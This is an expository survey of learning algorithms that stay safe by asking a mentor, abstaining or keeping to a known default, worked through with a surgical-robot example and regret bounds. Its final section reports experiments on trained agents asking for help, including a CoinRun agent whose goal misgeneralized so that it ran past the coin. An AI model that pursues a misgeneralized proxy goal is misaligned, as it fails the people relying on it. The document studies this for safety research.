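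This algorithm has no learner. It divides the scale into equal buckets, asks the first time a reading falls into a bucket, and copies that answer for later readings there. Once a bucket has received a fixed number of readings, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again in each half.

Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 buckets, and a bucket splits after 100 readings. The robot can go wrong only in the bucket that contains the surgeon's threshold. There, 100 readings add a risk of at most 100 × L/10,000, or 0.01 × L. Each split halves this limit, so the total never exceeds 0.02 × L. The adversary can make the robot disagree with the surgeon in nearly all of the million steps, but soon only over differences in stiffness too small to matter. The robot asks at most about 30,000 times.

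So some classes that no learner can handle in the standard setting become manageable when local generalization holds and a mentor is available. The 2025 paper leaves open whether this is true of every class with finite VC dimension.

### A known class and a fixed mentor

The robot must start with a policy class that contains the surgeon's policy. Suppose instead that the best policy in the class disagrees with her on 1% of operations. Over a million steps, the learner then makes at least 10,000 wrong proposals. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound on the total added risk is at least 10. The bound gets worse with a longer horizon, because the number of mistakes grows faster than ε shrinks.

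The guarantees above also cover only two actions. To handle more than two, the 2025 paper runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy predicts whether the surgeon would take that action. The regret and the number of questions both grow in proportion to the number of actions.

The theorem assumes the surgeon's policy stays fixed during the run, so it does not cover a surgeon who adopts a new technique or two surgeons who work alternate shifts. It also does not cover mistakes. If the surgeon once answers a question about an unfamiliar state with a dangerous cut, "cut" stays on the list and counts as familiar for every state within ε of that one. The robot repeats the mistake only if the learner also proposes a cut there, and one misleading spot check lowers a policy's weight only by a factor of e. This gives some protection, but neither paper proves how much.

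### The cost of computing a proposal

Hedge has to update the weight of every policy on its list. For threshold rules and a million steps, the list has 500,000 policies, which is manageable. For a class of VC dimension 10 and the same number of steps, the formula (41T)^d gives a list of about 10⁷⁶ policies.

Many researchers have tried to replace the list with ordinary training. They assume the learner can call an "oracle", a procedure that finds the policy in the class that best fits a given set of answers, and they count how often the learner has to call it.

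For a class with finite Littlestone dimension d, Littlestone's optimal learner makes at most d mistakes. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, explain that this learner is intractable, because even approximating d is. They prove that any learner that can examine the class only through an oracle must make on the order of 2^d mistakes in the worst case. For d = 10, that is about 1,000 instead of 10. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) gives a simple algorithm for a similar oracle, with a mistake bound that grows like 256^d. The number of mistakes can be large but does not grow with the horizon, so such a learner can replace Hedge in the surgical robot and the total added risk still goes to zero.

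If the surgeon's policy may lie outside the class, the algorithm needs many more oracle calls. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) reduces the number to about T^(v+1), where T is the number of steps and v is the VC dimension. Earlier methods needed T raised to a power exponential in the Littlestone dimension. Even with v = 1, a million steps take about 10¹² calls.

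When states are smooth, learning can take much less computation. In each round, the learner in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the scores of past answers, trains on the result with a single oracle call, and follows the resulting policy. It doesn't need to know σ, the horizon or the baseline distribution that defines smoothness, all of which are needed to build the list for Hedge. Its regret is at most about d√(T/σ), and the bound improves only to √(dT/σ) when some policy is always right.

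That rate is too slow for the surgical robot. With k spot checks, a learner whose mistakes grow like √k makes about T/√k wrong proposals in T rounds, which is at least √T. For the total risk to vanish, each mistake must add much less than 1/√T, so ε must be much smaller than 1/√T. The number of balls of that size is far more than T^(n/2). In two or more dimensions this exceeds T, so the bound allows the robot to ask at every step. In one dimension, a weaker guarantee still holds. The learner of Voitovych and colleagues makes the computation practical for smooth states, but for n ≥ 2 its bound does not keep both the risk and the number of questions low.

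### Measuring how unfamiliar a state is

The safety rule depends on the robot correctly measuring how far the present state is from the nearest listed state with the proposed action. The distance must be measured in the space where local generalization holds, though the robot doesn't need an explicit description of that space. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that recognises inputs unlike those a system has learned from, and call building one a major open problem. The 2025 paper adds that nobody knows whether the usual detectors measure a distance for which local generalization holds.

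Methods in that field usually test whether an input resembles the training data as a whole, but the surgical robot must test whether it resembles a case in which the surgeon took this particular action. In round 3 of the example, an ordinary detector would have classified the reading of 0.61 as familiar and let the robot leave the tissue alone.

If every measured distance is within a factor of two of the true one, a mistake can cause at most twice the loss. The balls have half the radius, so up to 2ⁿ times as many fit. For n = 10, the agent may ask up to about 1,000 times as many questions in unfamiliar states.

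Occasional complete failures of the detector are much worse. Suppose it lets through a small fraction of the wrong proposals made in unfamiliar states, where a mistake can be fatal. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps, the robot makes about 32 wrong proposals. To keep the risk from such failures below 1%, the detector can let through at most about one in 3,200 of them. With 100 million steps, the robot makes 100 wrong proposals, and the limit falls to one in 10,000.

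## Earning reward as well as staying safe in Markov decision processes

The guarantee in the previous section covers only safety, and it compares the robot with the surgeon only in the states the robot meets. A hospital also wants the work done, and in an MDP the robot's own actions affect which states it meets. Plaut and colleagues (2025) left open whether any algorithm can keep both regret and queries sublinear in an MDP where some states may be unreachable from others, with one run, no resets and no discounting.

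In their journal paper, Plaut and colleagues show that the algorithm from the previous section, unchanged, also achieves sublinear regret in MDPs. A first version of the result appeared in February 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*. They believe it is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. Kosoy's theorem covers only finite MDPs.

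### Two runs from the same start

Regret in this theorem is the surgeon's expected total reward minus the robot's when each works alone for T steps from the same starting state. Each passes through the states that result from their own actions.

In the Heaven or Hell example, suppose the surgeon takes the correct door and the robot takes the wrong one with probability q. Under this definition, the robot's regret over 10,000 steps is q × 9,999. If regret were measured on the robot's own path, it would be zero for every q.

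With q = 0.01, the regret is about 100 over 10,000 steps and about 10,000 over a million. Any fixed chance of entering a trap therefore makes regret linear. Regret can be sublinear only if the robot's chance of entering the trap shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, and the safety theorem guarantees this kind of subconstant chance.

Under this definition, the robot's regret does not include bad luck that the surgeon would have had too. A robot that copies her has zero regret even if the right door leads to Hell 5% of the time. It also has zero regret if she always takes the wrong door and it follows her.

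The robot needs to ask only one question about the two doors. The hard cases are long runs in which it keeps facing irreversible choices in states it has never seen.

### Why one kind of safety is not enough

Suppose that at each step the robot can operate or decline. A successful operation earns 1, and anything else earns 0. The surgeon always operates, succeeds nine times in ten and never does anything that would close the hospital. A robot that always declines never closes the hospital either, so its safety regret is zero if the payoff is the chance that the hospital stays open. But over a million steps it earns nothing, while the surgeon earns 900,000 in expectation, so its reward regret is 900,000. An agent can therefore avoid catastrophe in an MDP without earning any reward.

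Because the algorithm never observes payoffs, its safety bound holds for every payoff that satisfies local generalization. One such payoff is the chance that the next state is "the patient has had a successful operation". The surgeon scores 0.9 per step on this payoff and the robot that always declines scores 0, so the robot's safety regret is 900,000. An algorithm that is safe for all these payoffs therefore cannot always decline. "Catastrophe" now includes failing to reach any set of states that the surgeon would have reached, even good ones.

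### Worse states and worse actions

To bound the regret, Plaut and colleagues ask what the surgeon's actions would earn in the states that the robot visits. This splits the regret into two parts:

- **State-based regret** is the surgeon's reward on her own path minus the reward her actions would earn in the robot's states.
- **Action-based regret** is the reward her actions would earn in the robot's states minus the reward the robot earns there.

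| What happens | State-based | Action-based |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uses the worse of two sutures 450 times, losing 0.1 each time | 0 | 45 |
| The robot takes the door to Hell, with T = 10,000 | 9,999 | 0 |
| At step 100 of 10,000, the robot makes a cut that earns 0 instead of 1 and closes the hospital | 9,900 | 1 |

The robot acts differently from the surgeon only when its learner makes a wrong proposal, and each wrong action loses at most 1 unit of reward, so the action-based regret is at most the number of wrong proposals. In the previous section, that number was about 32 for states described by one number, a million steps and constants set to 1. This bound holds even if the reward jumps between neighbouring states. If the reward also satisfies local generalization, the proof can use the reward as the payoff, and the action-based regret is then at most the safety regret, 0.032.

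### How far the two paths can drift apart

The state-based part takes up most of the proof. Let the gap at step t be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the surgeon's chance of being in the set and the robot's (the total variation distance). Let R be the bound on the robot's safety regret, the total added risk.

1. Both runs start from the same state, so the gap is zero at step 1.
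2. If the robot took the surgeon's action at some step, the gap could not widen at that step. Following the same policy from two similar distributions of states leads to distributions that are at least as similar.
3. The gap can therefore widen only because the robot's action differs from hers. For some set X, the widening is at most the chance that her action would lead from the robot's state into X, minus the chance that the robot's action does.
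4. Now let the payoff at that step be the chance of moving into X. The widening is then at most the payoff the robot loses at that step by not doing what she would do.
5. Added up over the run, these losses are the robot's safety regret for this choice of payoffs, which is at most R. The gap is therefore at most R at every step.
6. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in different states costs at most R per step, or T × R in all.

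If the reward also satisfies local generalization, the action-based part adds at most R, so the regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1) × R. Otherwise, the regret is at most T × R plus the number of wrong actions. In the one-dimensional example, R is about 0.032, and this second bound is about 31,600 + 32 out of a million.

At each step, the proof picks the set X on which this particular robot does worst, so the payoffs depend on how the robot behaves. If the robot could see the payoffs and react to them, the argument would be circular. It works only because the same run satisfies the safety bound for all payoffs. The argument must also allow payoffs to change from step to step, since the worst set may change. The 2025 paper already allowed this, although it described it as "not a core part" of the problem.

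### What the factor T pays for

Because of the factor of T + 1, a tiny safety regret can mean a large loss of reward, and the factor cannot be much smaller when there are traps. A robot that takes the wrong door with probability q has a safety regret of q if the payoff is the chance of reaching Heaven. Its regret in the MDP is q × (T − 1), just below the bound.

For mistakes that can be put right, the factor is far too large. An older way of adding up regret assigns each wrong action the reward the surgeon would lose because of it if she took over immediately afterwards for the rest of the run. These losses add up exactly to the regret. If arriving in a worse state never reduces her later reward by more than 5 units, the bound in the example becomes 32 + 5 × 0.032, or about 32. The theorem's bound of 31,600 is for a hospital in which every mistake might be permanent.

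### The rate in one dimension and in ten

With the published settings, the regret and the number of queries both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the dimension of the state space.

| n | Exponent | Regret bound over a million steps | To halve the average loss, multiply the horizon by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 16 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 256 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 4.2 million |

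For n = 1, the robot loses about 3% of the possible reward and asks on about 3% of steps. For n = 10, it may lose more than half the reward while asking on more than half the steps. These figures assume that the constants equal 1. With the constants in the proof, threshold rules with σ = 0.01 and L = 1 have a safety regret of up to 0.81 over a million steps, and the regret bound is then about 811,000 out of a million.

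The better settings from the previous section lower the exponent to 2n/(2n+1). For n = 1 and a million steps, they give a regret bound of about 10,100 with 20,000 questions. Using 100,000 spot checks and ε = 0.00001 instead lowers the bound to 110, with at most about 200,000 questions. In ten dimensions, however, 100,000 spot checks and a matching ε of about 0.32 still allow a safety regret above 3, which is no guarantee.

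*Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner and Ryabko, 2013) has the same published regret exponent without a mentor. Its learner learns from rewards and competes with the best policy, but the paper assumes that the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, which excludes traps. Later work on similar state spaces, such as *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024), still assumes an ergodic MDP, in which the learner can always recover.

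### When the trap is a single state

The theorem requires either that the policy class has finite VC dimension and the states are smooth, or that the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension. In an MDP, smoothness means that from every state, whatever the robot does, the probability of landing in any given set of states is at most 1/σ times that set's probability under one fixed baseline distribution.

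If Hell is a single state and the wrong door always leads to it, the baseline must give Hell a probability of at least σ. A uniform distribution over a continuous range gives each state a probability of zero, so it cannot meet this requirement for any positive σ. The same problem arises for Heaven and for any state in which the robot can stay put.

The designers can fix this by moving half of the baseline's probability onto Hell, which only halves σ elsewhere. However, they have to know in advance which state is the trap, because the algorithm builds its list of candidate policies from the baseline. If the baseline puts no probability on a state, the list may contain no policy that agrees with the surgeon there. A robot that stays in that state could then make a wrong proposal at every remaining step.

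The baseline's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/σ states can ever follow an action with certainty. For σ = 0.01, that is 100 states. A deterministic environment with infinitely many states is therefore usually not smooth.

The safety guarantee also weakens when the state changes slowly. If a patient's blood pressure at the next step always lies within an interval that covers 1% of the scale, σ is at most 0.01 under a uniform baseline. If the interval covers 0.01% of the scale, σ is at most 0.0001, and the bound in the one-dimensional example allows about 316,000 wrong proposals, which is too many to guarantee any safety. Surgery monitored many times a second is closer to this case than to one with a new random patient at every step.

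The condition on the dynamics is unnecessary if the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension. For example, a list of 1,000 candidate policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 9, and the trap can then be a single state that nobody has identified. Threshold rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, but they can also do without the condition, because the step from safety to reward works for any algorithm that never sees the payoffs and has a safety bound that holds for all of them. The bucket algorithm from the previous section is one such algorithm. Its safety regret over a million steps is at most 0.02 × L, even if an adversary picks the exact states. With L = 1, its regret in an MDP is at most about 20,000, with about 30,000 questions, provided that the reward satisfies local generalization and a single number still describes every state.

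### The same encoding for safety and dynamics

The safety theorem assumes that what the surgeon does in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. The MDP theorem makes the stronger assumption that her action in a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution over next states as her action in the present one. The total variation distance between the two distributions must be at most L times the distance between the two states.

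Suppose the mentor closes wounds with blue thread when the tissue's stiffness is below 0.5 and with green thread otherwise. Both threads hold equally well, so the robot can confuse them without risk to the patient. But if the state records the thread's colour, the two threads always lead to different next states, and the total variation distance between the next-state distributions is 1 even for readings of 0.499 and 0.501. No value of L satisfies the assumption for all pairs of readings, so the theorem does not apply.

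This happens because the proof limits how much the two paths differ, regardless of which is better. The designers could drop the colour from the state, but if the colour affected later operations, the environment would no longer be an MDP. The thread would not be a problem under the older way of adding up regret, which needs only the surgeon's expected future reward to be similar after either action.

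Precise actions cause similar trouble. If a robot arm places a needle at exactly 10.00 or 10.01 mm, the two results don't overlap, so their distance is again 1. If a tremor spreads each placement with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the distance falls to about 0.04. Some randomness in the dynamics therefore helps the robot meet both this assumption and smoothness.

All of this must also hold in the encoding the robot uses to measure unfamiliarity. A detector that recognises dangerous differences between patients may be good enough for the safety theorem but still miss differences that affect what happens next in a patient's treatment.

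### No worse than the surgeon, and no better

If the gap between the two distributions of states is at most 0.032, the robot can be in good states at most 3.2 percentage points more or less often than the surgeon. The proof therefore also limits how far the robot can outperform her. Suppose she always uses a technique that earns 0.5 per operation, although another earns 1. Over a million steps in one dimension, again with constants of 1, the robot's average reward is between 0.47 and 0.53.

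Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor, because it knows the reward of every state and needs the advisor to take the best action only now and then. Plaut and colleagues leave rewards out of their model because their algorithm would not use them. Nobody has to write down a reward function, so a badly written one cannot mislead the robot. But the robot will keep using a technique it has seen fail a hundred times if the mentor would.

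Ebtekar and Cohen's golden-handcuffs agent does learn from rewards. It can surpass its mentors and needs neither a distance between states nor a policy class. But they measure its regret from the agent's own history, so an agent in Hell has no regret, and the guarantee against traps comes entirely from a separate safety theorem. Under the definition of Plaut and colleagues, entering Hell at step 1 adds nearly T units of regret, and a single theorem covers both safety and reward.

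### The horizon has to be known

Restarting the algorithm in longer and longer phases removes the need to fix the horizon in advance, but the total added risk then stays bounded instead of going to zero.

This is a much greater loss for reward. The factor of T turns the constant risk of 0.063 in the previous section's example into a linear regret bound, about 6% of all possible reward at every later horizon. As with the two doors, a fixed chance of entering a trap can cause regret that large. A hospital that wants sublinear regret has to decide at the start how long the robot will run and set its caution accordingly.

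### Lower bounds

The impossibility theorem for general mentors also applies to reward. In the example with 100,000 sections, each with its own coin toss, suppose a wrong action carries a small risk of closing the hospital for good, and every step before that earns 1. This is a valid MDP whose dynamics satisfy local generalization. If the robot asks 10,000 questions over a million steps, the hospital stays open to the end about 32% of the time, and the robot loses about 40% of the reward on average. If the robot asks ever more rarely as the horizon grows, the adversary can push the share of reward lost towards 100%. Some limit on the surgeon's policy is therefore necessary for earning reward as well as for staying safe.

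The best possible rate for learnable policy classes is unknown. Plaut and colleagues give no lower bound for this case, and their published exponent is not optimal, since the better settings improve on it. Ortner and Ryabko prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √T in their setting without traps. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000, while the bound published by Plaut and colleagues gives 31,600 in one dimension. Ortner and Ryabko's learner has no mentor, however, so their lower bound does not carry over directly to a robot that can ask for help.

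## Learning when not to act, without a mentor

The guarantees for cutting tissue and for earning reward both depend on a surgeon who answers when the robot asks. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove the surgeon and let the robot decline any case instead. They do this because providing a human supervisor for every AI system may be too expensive as the number of systems grows.

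The robot arrives with a policy that works well on patients like those it trained on. For each new patient it either commits, which means operating as it was trained to, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. A list of n numbers describes each patient, with the typical training patient at 0, so distance from 0 measures how unfamiliar a patient is. The model has four assumptions:

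- Committing earns a positive reward for the typical patient.
- The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- Patients arrive independently from one fixed distribution, which the robot does not know.
- The robot sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

Regret compares the robot with someone who makes the better choice for every patient. The robot's choices do not affect which patient comes next, so measuring regret along the robot's own path leaves nothing out. The model has no traps, and a catastrophe in it is a single loss too large to earn back.

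### When one trial is too many

UCB, the optimistic rule from the bandit section, tries every action at least once, which does little harm if a trial can lose at most one unit. Suppose instead that a single number x describes each patient, operating earns 1 − |x|, and x follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. About 6% of patients are then more than 10 units from the typical patient, and 0.6% are more than 100 units away. Patients between 10 and 100 units away add about 1.5 units to the expected loss from one operation, those between 100 and 1,000 units away add another 1.5, and each further tenfold range adds about the same. A robot that operates on its first patient regardless of x therefore has infinite expected regret from that decision alone. Liaw and Plaut prove this for every distribution with an infinite average distance from the typical patient. Operating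 only with some fixed probability, or waiting a fixed number of rounds first, does not help.

Caution can't always keep regret low either. Suppose the horizon T is 10,000, L is 1 and every patient is 10,000 units from the typical one. In one world each operation earns 1, and in an otherwise identical world each operation loses 9,999. A robot that ever operates loses at least 9,999 in the second world, and a robot that never operates gives up 10,000 in the first. The average regret over the two worlds is therefore at least 4,999.5, the same as in the two-door example.

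### The trusted region

The algorithm works between these extremes.

1. It draws a trusted region, which contains every state within ln T of the typical patient. It always abstains outside this region.
2. It divides the region into cubes, or bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. For each bin it keeps the average reward of its operations there. To this it adds one margin for noise and another for how much the reward can vary within a bin.
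4. If the sum is below zero, it never operates in that bin again. Otherwise it operates.

The region is "trusted" only in the sense that a mistake there does limited harm. Operating on the typical patient earns a positive reward, which falls by at most L per unit of distance from that patient, so no operation in the region loses more than about L × ln T. Inside the region the robot is optimistic about each bin, as UCB would be, and outside it the robot always assumes the worst.

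The radius is about 9.2 for a horizon of 10,000 and 13.8 for a million, so a robot that will run longer accepts more unusual patients from the start. In the mentor algorithm, by contrast, a longer horizon makes the robot more careful at every step.

### A million patients

Suppose, as before, that operating earns 1 − |x|, but x now follows a normal distribution with variance 5. The noise has variance 1 and L is 1. For one million patients, there are about 2,760 bins, each 0.01 wide. After k operations in a bin, the margin for noise is about √(112/k), using the standard constant in Hoeffding's inequality. The table shows what happens if the observed averages equal their true values.

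| Distance from typical patient | Reward for operating | Operations needed to rule out the bin | Patients in the bin | Total loss in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | 1,740 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 13,800 | 1,580 | 158 |
| 2 | −1 | 115 | 1,200 | 115 |
| 5 | −4 | 8 | 146 | 32 |
| 7 | −6 | 4 | 13 | 24 |
| 20 | −19 | outside the region | 0 | 0 |

Severe harm is easy to detect, so the robot gives up quickly on the worst bins. It never rules out the bin at 1.1, but operating there does little harm.

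The cautious robot's total regret over all the bins is about 90,000, compared with about 960,000 for a robot that always operated and about 175,000 for one that always declined. It therefore gains about 175,000 on the patients it suits and loses about 90,000 on the others. Much of that loss is avoidable in principle, because the robot learns about each bin from scratch. Liaw and Plaut note that results in one bin are also evidence about its neighbours, and that a good record near the edge could justify a larger region, but their algorithm uses neither idea.

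### The bound, and why patients must be independent

The proof divides the regret into three parts. Patients outside the region cost at most 1 each. A clearly harmful bin costs a limited amount before the robot rules it out. A borderline bin may stay open forever, but each operation there loses only about as much as the reward varies across a bin. Narrower bins reduce the third part and increase the second, and the chosen width balances them. Up to a constant that depends on L and the noise, the expected regret is at most

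T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that a patient falls outside the region).

A robot that always declines can guarantee regret of at most T. With n = 1 and all constants set to 1, the first term of the bound falls below T only after about 24 million patients. With n = 10, this takes about 10³⁹⁰ patients.

The second term depends on the tails of the distribution. It is negligible in the normal example. When patients follow a Cauchy distribution, about 4.6% fall outside the region at a million steps and 2.3% at 10¹² steps. A robot that would have operated perfectly on everyone therefore turns away about 46,000 of its first million patients.

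The proof uses independence in two places, the first of which is the average reward in each bin. Liaw and Plaut imagine a tape of rewards for each bin, drawn before the first patient arrives. Each time the robot operates in a bin, it gets the next reward on that bin's tape. The tape can stand in for the real rewards because the robot treats everyone in a bin alike and its past results do not affect who comes next. If an adversary sent the easier patients in a bin first, the early average would be too high, but by at most the amount the reward varies within the bin. This part of the proof could probably work without independence.

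The other place is harder to repair. Because the distribution is fixed, a region whose radius grows like ln T eventually contains nearly all patients. If the patients could change as the horizon grew, an adversary could keep them all outside that region, as in the impossibility example. Liaw and Plaut leave drifting and adversarial patients to future work.

### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran the algorithm on one-dimensional states, with horizons of up to 500,000 steps and ten runs per setting. They drew the states from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for operating in state x was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard optimistic algorithm that also uses bins.

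The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations, and the optimistic one did well in three. When operating always earned a reward of 1, it carried no risk. With normal states, dangerous patients were too rare to matter. The optimistic algorithm lost heavily only when Cauchy states were combined with a reward of 1 − |x|. The most extreme of 500,000 Cauchy patients is typically several hundred thousand units from zero, so operating on that one patient can lose more reward than the robot could gain from all the others. The cautious algorithm never operated on such patients and still learned when it should operate.

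Liaw and Plaut present these runs as illustrations, not as a rigorous test. They found no risk-sensitive algorithm suitable for a fair comparison, and they gave the simulated robot L, the noise level and the location of the typical patient.

### What abstention gives up

The robot needs an action that is certain to do no harm. Declining to perform a cosmetic operation may be such an action, but declining to treat a burst appendix is not, and neither is stopping halfway through any operation. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, also assumes a risk-free action, and gives self-driving cars and spy drones as examples of systems that cannot stay safe by doing nothing.

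The post deals with large losses differently. Standard regret bounds grow with the range of possible rewards, which the post takes to be as large as 10²⁰. Its learner can turn any step into a test, which reveals the risk of the chosen action but earns no reward. Over T steps, the regret and the number of tests then both grow like T^(5/6), however large the worst loss is. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100,000 tests in a million steps, and somebody has to supply them, perhaps with simulations or human labels. The learner also needs estimates of how often each action needs testing, and these must never be too low.

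Without such tests, Liaw and Plaut's robot has to harm people to learn that an operation is harmful. In the example, it harms 115 patients in a single bin before it stops. A mentor could have told it to decline the first patient. The robot also learns nothing from the patients it declines, so it never finds out whether it could have helped those outside the region.

The guarantee is sublinear regret, which is weaker than the subconstant regret that Plaut and colleagues require for irreparable harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed horizon T, since any given loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. That assumption is reasonable for money but not for permanent injuries.

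*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) covers a related problem in which the learner either predicts a label or abstains, and sees the right label only if it predicts. Its guarantees still hold under this restriction, with a slightly worse dependence on the VC dimension, but they apply only to the number of wrong predictions and don't account for how much harm each one does.

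### Keeping most of a known default

An older approach replaces the mentor with a default whose results are known. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new web pages without ever falling more than 10% below its current revenue. In general, at every step, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned.

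Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, tracks a budget, which is the reward earned so far minus the reward the rule requires. At each step it finds the arm UCB would pull and calculates the lowest budget that pulling this arm could plausibly leave, counting every untested arm as worth 0. It pulls the arm if that budget is not negative and uses the default otherwise.

Suppose the familiar suture is known to hold half the time, α is 0.1, and a new suture in fact holds 60% of the time. Each use of the familiar suture earns 0.5 where the rule requires 0.45, so it adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial of the new suture might earn nothing, so it uses up 0.45 of the budget. The robot must therefore use the familiar suture nine times before its first trial, and about 900 times during the first 100 trials. After that, the evidence for the new suture starts to justify further trials. With a 1% failure probability,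 the robot uses the familiar suture about 1,600 times in all, for a regret of about 160, however long it runs.

For K new arms the regret is at most of order

√(KTℓ) + Kℓ/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the default's average reward and ℓ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the ordinary price of learning and the second is the price of caution, which hardly grows with T. A simpler method that saves up a budget before starting to explore can instead multiply the whole √T term by 1/(αμ₀), or 20 here. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must pay at least a constant times K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the rule applies only at the final step. For the suture example, their explicit bound over a million operations is about 11,000, some 70 times the estimate above.

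All of this assumes that no trial earns less than 0. If one use of the new suture could lose 10,000 units, the robot would have to use the familiar one 200,000 times to cover the loss. If the loss had no limit, no budget would be enough. Liaw and Plaut avoid the problem by assuming that losses grow gradually with distance. The budget rule also allows harm by design. With α = 0.1, the robot may complete up to 50,000 fewer successful closures than the default over a million operations.

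### Conservative learning since 2016

In an MDP, going back to the default may not undo the damage, because an exploratory policy can lead to states from which even the baseline policy struggles to recover (*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Later results mostly avoid this problem with resets. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the learner to stay close to the baseline in every episode, so good episodes cannot make up for a bad one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the rule to the expected reward of each action.

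Other work has tried to use the default less. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that the original algorithms often use the default for far longer than the rule requires, partly because their estimates of past rewards are too low. It also points out that some actions could both build the budget and teach the learner something.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, do this for a learner that shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. Pairing the default with itself would teach the learner nothing, so their algorithm pairs it with the most informative promising item. The pair always satisfies the rule, because the rule scores only the better item. Scoring only the better item suits search results, where a user can ignore the worse one, but not surgery, where a patient cannot ignore one of two operations.

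The strictest version limits the total loss relative to the default to a constant or a logarithm of T, rather than a fraction of the default's reward. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015) shows why this is difficult. If an algorithm's worst-case regret against one arm is at most B, its regret against some other arm must be at least of order TK/B, where K is the number of arms. With two arms, a million steps and B = 14, that lower bound is about 140,000, ignoring constant factors.

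*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) avoids this result by using a random default that plays each action some of the time. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, extend the idea to actions made of several parts, such as routes made of roads, where the default only needs to use each part some of the time. Their algorithm mixes a learner with the default and gives the learner more weight as evidence builds up that the learner does better. Its expected regret grows like ln T against the default and roughly like √T against any fixed action, and it does not need to know the horizon.

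The drawback of this result is its condition on the default. Hu and colleagues prove that without the condition, keeping regret logarithmic against the default can force a nearly linear loss against the best action. For a hospital, the condition means that current practice must already include every technique the robot might adopt, even those that turn out to be dangerous.

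## What happens when trained agents are allowed to ask

The theorems that rely on a mentor assume that the agent can tell when it needs one. For example, the algorithm that asks in unfamiliar states needs a reliable measure of the distance between states. Since 2024, several groups have given trained agents a helper and recorded when the agents asked for help. These experiments test the theorems' assumptions that the mentor's policy is fixed, the distance measure is reliable, answers arrive in time and errors are permanent. None of the experiments checks a regret bound.

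### The coin that moved

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network step by step towards higher reward. The coin was always at the far right in training but at a random location in the test levels, where the agent jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and any other outcome earns nothing.

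The mentor was a second PPO agent, trained on levels with moved coins. At each step, a rule decided whether the first agent acted alone or asked the mentor. If it asked, the mentor supplied the action for that step only, and the first agent learned nothing from it. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The network gives every action a score (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities. Depending on the rule, the agent asked when the highest probability or the highest logit was low, when the probability or the logit of its chosen action was low, or when the probabilities were spread too evenly. To set the thresholds, Trinh and colleagues recorded these quantities on the training levels. A threshold that would flag 20% of steps there made the agent ask on about 20% of steps in the new levels, and the rates matched just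 as closely at other thresholds. By these measures, the agent was about as uncertain in the new levels as in the training levels.

All five rules still beat playing without help, even when the agent asked rarely, and they did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Asking at the wall can still help in CoinRun, because the level continues until time runs out, but a surgical robot that asks after cutting the wrong artery has asked too late.

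Two more rules used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map the training observations into a small ball and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. Deep SVDD barely beat the first five rules when applied to the raw screen image, but did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Asking at random with a fixed probability beat the first five rules by a wide margin and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions came earlier in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

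Random asking works in CoinRun because help is useful at many different steps. If a single step determines the outcome, an agent that asks at random on 20% of steps faces that step alone 80% of the time. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the other rules time their requests badly than that random asking is safe.

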